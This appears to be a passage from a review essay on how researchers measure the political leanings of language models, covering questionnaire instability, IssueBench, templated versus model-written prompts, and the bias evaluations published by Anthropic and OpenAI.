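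Training could well reduce one kind of instability and increase another. A better model should give the same answer despite a typo or a change of option label from A to 1. But it may also become better at detecting who is asking and what the text is for. Trhlik and colleagues found that context sensitivity tended to rise with capability in their small sample.

### Multiple choice and free text again

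Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also compared multiple choice with free text, the closest recent counterpart to the last of the 2024 experiments. The models wrote free-text answers of up to 50 words, and three of the ten models rated the stance of every answer. For the seven open models, the two formats gave results on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases, with a correlation of 0.58.

This looks similar to 2024, when GPT-3.5 and Mistral changed their majority answer on about a third of the propositions, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. Any two of the three rating models agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral only 70–78% of the time, and their combined rating matched the human consensus on 80.5% of a sample, so some of the mismatch between formats must come from the ratings. The 2024 replies were much easier to classify because the models were instructed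 to take a clear side.

Framing also affected the models' free-text answers. Loaded vocabulary had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models, but when the question contained a partisan assumption, such as that immigration lowers wages, eight of the ten moved further in free text. Debevc and colleagues found that asking a model to write something before it picks an option changes its position on the compass.

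Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, ask for a model's stance on politicians' social media posts with five multiple-choice prompts and two free-text ones, and drop any post on which the methods contradict each other. This filtering makes the resulting list of the model's positions more trustworthy, but it also makes the model look more settled than it is unless readers see how many posts were dropped.

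### The case for questionnaires

Defenders of questionnaires can point out that the general direction of the results held up in most of these tests. David Rozado found mostly left-of-centre results across 11 instruments in 2024, and Bernardelle and colleagues cite that work to justify using the PCT. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on three instruments. In the parliamentary study, rewording changed some individual votes but not the overall ideological pattern. Unstable answers to individual items can still give a good average, just as a poll can be accurate even if some respondents tick the wrong box.

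Cost is the other argument. Bernardelle and colleagues had seven models answer 62 propositions as 200,000 characters under three conditions:

7 × 62 × 200,000 × 3 = 260.4 million answers

Nobody could afford to generate and classify that many essays. A fixed format also suits before-and-after comparisons, such as Feng and colleagues' training experiments.

The agreement between instruments is weaker support than it seems, because most of them share a format. If that format affects the answers, it will affect them similarly across those instruments. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared two instruments that differ more, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and actual Swiss referendums, and concludes that the measured bias depends on the instrument. Averages can also hide differences between topics. The larger models that Ceron and colleagues tested took left-wing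 positions on the environment and welfare but right-wing ones on law and order, and had no consistent preferences on migration or foreign policy. A questionnaire can support the claim that a model leans left on average when surveyed, but that average is a poor basis for predicting its answer to a particular question about asylum.

### One character or many

The dispute about methods depends partly on what it would mean for a language model to have values. One view is that training produces a single character, which prompts reveal more or less clearly. The coherent value systems that Mazeika and colleagues report fit this view. If this view is right, researchers should address unstable answers by measuring better, using many prompts and averaging the results.

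On the opposite view, a model can play many characters, and the prompt selects one. Bernardelle and colleagues had models answer as invented people, who were not yet given political labels. The characters covered 14% of the political compass for the model with the smallest range and 49% for Llama 3.1 70B. An average over such varied characters would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of prompts.

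The newer evidence still fits the middle position that Röttger and colleagues took in 2024. Even when models were assigned 200,000 characters to play, their answers clustered in the left-libertarian quadrant, so they have a default that many prompts don't change. But a few words about the asker can change it, and so can a different task. Trhlik and colleagues describe a model's values as a "context-indexed family of stances", which means that a description of those values is incomplete without the setting, except for values that barely vary, such as preferring a cure for Alzheimer's to a nuclear war.

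Survey researchers have long known that people, too, adjust their answers to the interviewer, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat their result as the machine version of this effect. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt's phrasing shifted models' PCT scores, and so did further training, whether or not the training text was political. They argue that people, unlike models, don't change their answers because someone says "state your opinion" instead of "answer this question", or because they have just read some mathematical formulae. That is plausible for such trivial changes, but it would be too strong as a claim about wording in general.

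The more important difference may be that researchers can check a person's answers against what that person does outside the survey. Someone who shades their answers to please a conservative interviewer still votes, donates and argues with relatives, so pollsters can treat the shaded answers as errors. A chatbot's answers can only be checked against its responses to other prompts. No single prompt obviously reveals its real opinion, so the sensible comparison is with its responses to the prompts that users actually write.

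## The recommendations and the evaluations built on them

Röttger and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with advice on measuring the values that a language model expresses. They recommended that researchers test what users are likely to do in a specific application, run extensive robustness tests, and limit their claims to the setting they tested instead of making global claims about the model.

If the worry is that chatbots will sway their users, researchers should examine the kind of text users get from them. In 2024, questionnaire answers often failed to predict that text. Robustness tests matter because every change to the prompts affected the results, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much another reasonable prompt would change it.

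Local claims follow from both points, and they matter more because the press follows this research. The Washington Post, Forbes and Politico all covered the study by Motoki and colleagues. A typical headline would be "ChatGPT is left-wing". A local version, based on the 2024 experiments, might read:

> In January 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave left-libertarian answers to the Political Compass Test in English when researchers told it that the user would lose their job unless it picked one of four options. Its position varied by up to three points across ten wordings of the question.

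A claim this narrow would not make the news, but it makes clear that the test did not cover how the model writes a blog post about taxes. A claim can also be too local to be useful, since few people need to know how a model answered one prompt on one day. The most useful local claims concern settings that many users share, which is another reason to test realistic tasks. Röttger and colleagues accept that consistent results from a large and varied set of tests could support broader claims, though no finite set of outputs can guarantee how a model will behave elsewhere.

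### Separating noise from signal

Changes in a model's answers may be small compared with the differences that researchers want to interpret. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared the two for surveys of cultural values in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as abortion, national pride and trust in other people. Social scientists use these questions to place countries on a two-dimensional chart, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, and some researchers have placed language models on it too.

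For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Here the sampling noise, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The wording effect, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. If repeated runs vary by 0.3 points, rewordings by 0.9 and models by 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the noise exceeds the typical difference between models.

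The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries. The steadiest model moved by at most 0.11 units.

The 42% figure depends partly on a cautious formula, which adds the two kinds of noise together. If they are independent, this overstates their combined size. In the example above, the usual formula for independent noise gives √(0.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.95, which is below the threshold. But the researchers probably underestimated the noise in some commercial models. They recorded no sampling noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because they could not vary its random seed.

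The ratio also depends on which other models are in the study. If all the models give similar answers, the signal is small, and even a fairly steady model can fail. An unsteady model can also pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer about homosexuality under 25 of 29 rewordings, yet the median ratio for that question was only 0.57. The ratio is therefore better at showing whether a survey can distinguish between models than whether one model has a settled position. Nguyen and Ahmad also stress that it tests reliability, not validity, since a model could answer with perfect consistency without its answers meaningfully reflecting a culture.

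### How IssueBench works

A reliable survey would still leave open what a model writes for its users. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, in *IssueBench* (2026), approached that question directly, with prompts based on real requests for help with writing, one of the most common uses of chatbots. They wanted to measure issue bias, which they define as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue. They built the prompts as follows:

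1. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five datasets of real conversations with chatbots. Removing other languages and obviously irrelevant prompts, such as coding questions, left about 408,000.
2. GPT-4 picked out the 32,100 prompts that had something to do with politics. It was right about 94.7% of a sample of 1,000 that people had labelled.
3. A clustering program grouped similar prompts. The researchers discarded groups of spam and very toxic prompts, among others, and named one issue for each of the remaining 212 groups.
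4. They gave each issue a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".
5. Four graduate students turned 8,700 requests for writing help into templates by replacing the issue with a blank. They kept the users' spelling, so one template is "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". This produced 3,916 different templates.
6. Combining everything gave 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

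The templates are realistic in their wording, but the students had to remove more than the issue from slightly more than half of them. For example, the user behind the "poeem" template wanted a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment that included an insult.

The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models and collected nearly 26 million responses. Llama 3.1 70B classified the stance of each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a neutral or ambivalent middle, and labelled refusals separately. On 500 responses that people had labelled, its macro F1 score was 0.77. This score runs from 0 to 1, weights each label equally, and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised it to 0.88. In a later check on 900 responses, the classifier matched the human label 77% of the time and confused positive and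 negative texts only five times. It is more reliable at identifying which side a text takes than at judging how one-sided the text is.

### What the models wrote

Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its responses get the same label, which can be neutral. With neutral framings, the ten models had a clear stance on between 156 and 180 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had clear stances on the most issues, with 67 positive, 69 neutral and 44 negative.

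Many of the negative stances are unsurprising, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion, but it wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. "Helping the homeless" was also among its most positive issues, but few people would write an essay against that, so the result is weak evidence of the model's politics.

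The models usually followed instructions to take a side. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive on 167 of the 212 issues under positive framing, and consistently negative on 197 under negative framing. Of the 45 issues where positive framing failed, 33 had no majority label, and the model wrote mostly negative texts about only one. Some of these failures are welcome, because the positive framings include praise for crimes.

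Subtler resistance was more common. On 77 positively framed issues, GPT-4o-mini typically took the requested side but added a point against it. The classifier probably overcounts these responses, since in the 900-response check it labelled 53 of 203 entirely positive texts as "mostly pro" and made the opposite mistake only 16 times. Across issues, the more often the models wrote entirely positive texts by default, the less often they wrote entirely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.58).

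The models had very similar mixes of stances. The researchers compared these mixes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no overlap. Averaged over the issues, the divergence was below 0.03 for every pair of models. Visible differences are still possible at that level, since by the standard formula, two models that split 60–40 and 40–60 between two stances have a divergence of about 0.03. The models disagreed most about internet restrictions in China and China's political system, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the others.

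For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. For both the visitors and the models' texts, they subtracted the share against each issue from the share in favour. On this scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues, and sometimes went further than either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5.

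The researchers limit this finding to the 20 issues and warn that the website's visitors may not represent American voters. Another weakness of the scale is that visitors had to answer yes or no, while the models could write neutral texts. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue and look closer to whichever party was more divided. This can't explain the models' strong support for same-sex marriage, but it makes the average distances harder to interpret.

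### A direction in the average

IssueBench suggests that models' stances are less random than the "spinning arrow" of the 2024 title implies. Single answers still vary, but the average over many realistic prompts is stable. Röttger and colleagues found that 250 randomly chosen prompt templates gave nearly the same mix of stances as all 1,000, with an average divergence of 0.001.

Individual users don't receive the average, though. If 500 of 1,000 texts about an issue were mostly positive, 300 neutral and 200 negative, the model would count as having a clear stance, even though half of its users would have received a neutral or negative text. The threshold can also be too strict. A model that wrote 45% entirely positive and 45% mostly positive texts would not meet it, even though 90% of its texts favoured the same side. In practice, the most common label rarely covered less than half of the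 responses and often covered well over half.

The stability also depends on drawing every sample from the same pool of templates. A different kind of prompt might give a different average, and the models might take one side in essays and another in rap lyrics. Röttger and colleagues leave differences between templates to future work. Those differences could be large, given how much the task affected models' choices in the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues.

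The language of the prompt also affects the stances models express. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested four models in English and Chinese, using 100 translated IssueBench templates with 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China drawn from news coverage. All four models wrote more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's share of entirely positive texts rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 6.0% to 22.1%.

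The Chinese models were less critical than the American ones on subjects such as Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs. On average, though, switching the prompt language changed the mix of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models (a divergence of 0.066 against 0.056). A local claim about a model's stance on China therefore has to include the prompt language.

### The trouble with templates

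A template needs a phrase that fits its blank, while real users mix topic and opinion in many ways. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, argues that this makes templated prompts unnatural and can imply a stance. It also produces framings that hardly anyone believes, such as climate change being good. A model might recognise such prompts as a test and answer differently, though Chalkidis did not check this.

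To test realism, Chalkidis compared real prompts from chat logs with templated prompts and with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions and real examples. Three people and three language models ranked the prompts within 120 sets of three by how likely a real person was to have typed each one, with ties allowed. A lower average rank means a more realistic prompt.

| Type of prompt | Ranked first by people | Average rank from people | Ranked first by models | Average rank from models |
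|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.2% | 1.25 | 39.5% | 1.71 |
| Model-written | 36.1% | 1.26 | 45.0% | 1.56 |
| Templated | 24.7% | 1.53 | 15.5% | 2.26 |

The human raters often disagreed with one another, but on average they could hardly tell model-written prompts from real ones and found templated prompts less realistic than both. This was also true for requests for writing help, although the gap between templated prompts and the other two kinds was slightly smaller.

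Chalkidis then gave GPT 5.4 mini 2,700 templated and 2,700 model-written prompts on six topics. The prompts asked for information and opinions as well as writing help. Three other models rated the responses on a scale from −2 to 2. With neutral prompts, the average lean was 0.48 points from the centre for templated prompts and 0.07 for model-written ones. When the prompts asked for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned 1.63 points towards urgent action with templated prompts and 0.39 with model-written ones. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

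The phrases in the blanks seem to cause much of the gap. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that a response is needed. The phrase for Ukraine mentioned "the Russian invasion". Those two topics account for 85% of the difference between the methods in neutral settings. On the other four topics, the methods differed by about 0.1 points on average.

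This is good evidence that a leading phrase can distort a supposedly neutral test, but not that IssueBench is wrong by the same amount, because Chalkidis wrote new phrases instead of using those in IssueBench. Some of IssueBench's own phrases, like "helping the homeless", have a similar problem, but many, like "capitalism", do not.

The model-written prompts probably don't give the true answer either. Chalkidis instructed Claude to make neutral writing requests ask for balanced content, so a model that responds with a balanced essay is following instructions. IssueBench's neutral prompts leave the stance open to see which one the model takes. The requests for information are a fairer comparison because they don't ask for balance. The gap there remains large for climate change and Ukraine, so the criticism still holds, but the overall figure of 0.07 probably understates how far the model leans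 by default.

Model-written prompts have their own drawbacks. Every prompt in the study reflects one model's portrayal of how users write and how partisans sound. Early versions were mostly about the United States, and some later ones mentioned a war without identifying it, so Chalkidis had Claude repair them. The responses to these prompts were also more hedged, and the judges agreed less about them. However, people identified the intended stance much more reliably in model-written prompts than in templated ones. Chalkidis suggests mixing prompts from several models, which would at least make the results less dependent on one model.

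### How AI companies measure political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI both published evaluations in late 2025 that use free-text answers instead of questionnaires. They measure different things.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving models pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful and well supported. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

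Later Claude models have scored about the same. Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises*, a news summary, gives 2026 scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company's June 2026 models performed similarly to their predecessors on prompts about bias. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can identify a model that does badly, but it is of little use for comparing the best models.

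The tasks resemble things that users ask for, and Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app. But it tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so their scores describe the bare models, not the products most people use. The test also doesn't measure default stances. A model that favours one side whenever the user leaves the choice open could still get a perfect score by writing equally good essays for both sides on request.

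Anthropic's main robustness check was to change the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. The two model graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a response that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Changing the grader does not test whether different wordings would change the results. The evaluation has 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine tasks, an average of only one pair for each combination of topic and task. Anthropic mostly limits its claims to the setting it tested. It says that it focused on American politics and single responses, and that other measures might give quite different results.

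OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five problems: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

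Varying the slant is a useful robustness test because it shows how the user's tone affects the answer. But OpenAI used one of the tested models as the grader and reports no comparison with a grader from another company. OpenAI did check the grader against reference responses written to the company's own standard of objectivity.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of ChatGPT traffic, which is the most direct test of real use. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses, including those about recipes and code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the estimate would be compatible with bias in up to 1% of the political ones. A rate for political conversations alone would be more informative.

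The two companies and the IssueBench team also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of a policy and the model adds a paragraph of objections. Röttger and colleagues count this as a mild distortion of what the user wanted, while Anthropic scores it separately, with a higher number meaning that the model considers counterarguments more often. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only when the user has not asked for it. A change that improves a model's score on one company's test could therefore lower its score on another test.

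OpenAI tested American English in detail and says early results suggest that its framework "generalizes globally", because the same kinds of bias appear across regions. The categories of bias may generalize, but Lim and Röttger's results show that the direction of a model's stance can change with the language. A low bias score in English is therefore weak evidence about the answers users get in Chinese.
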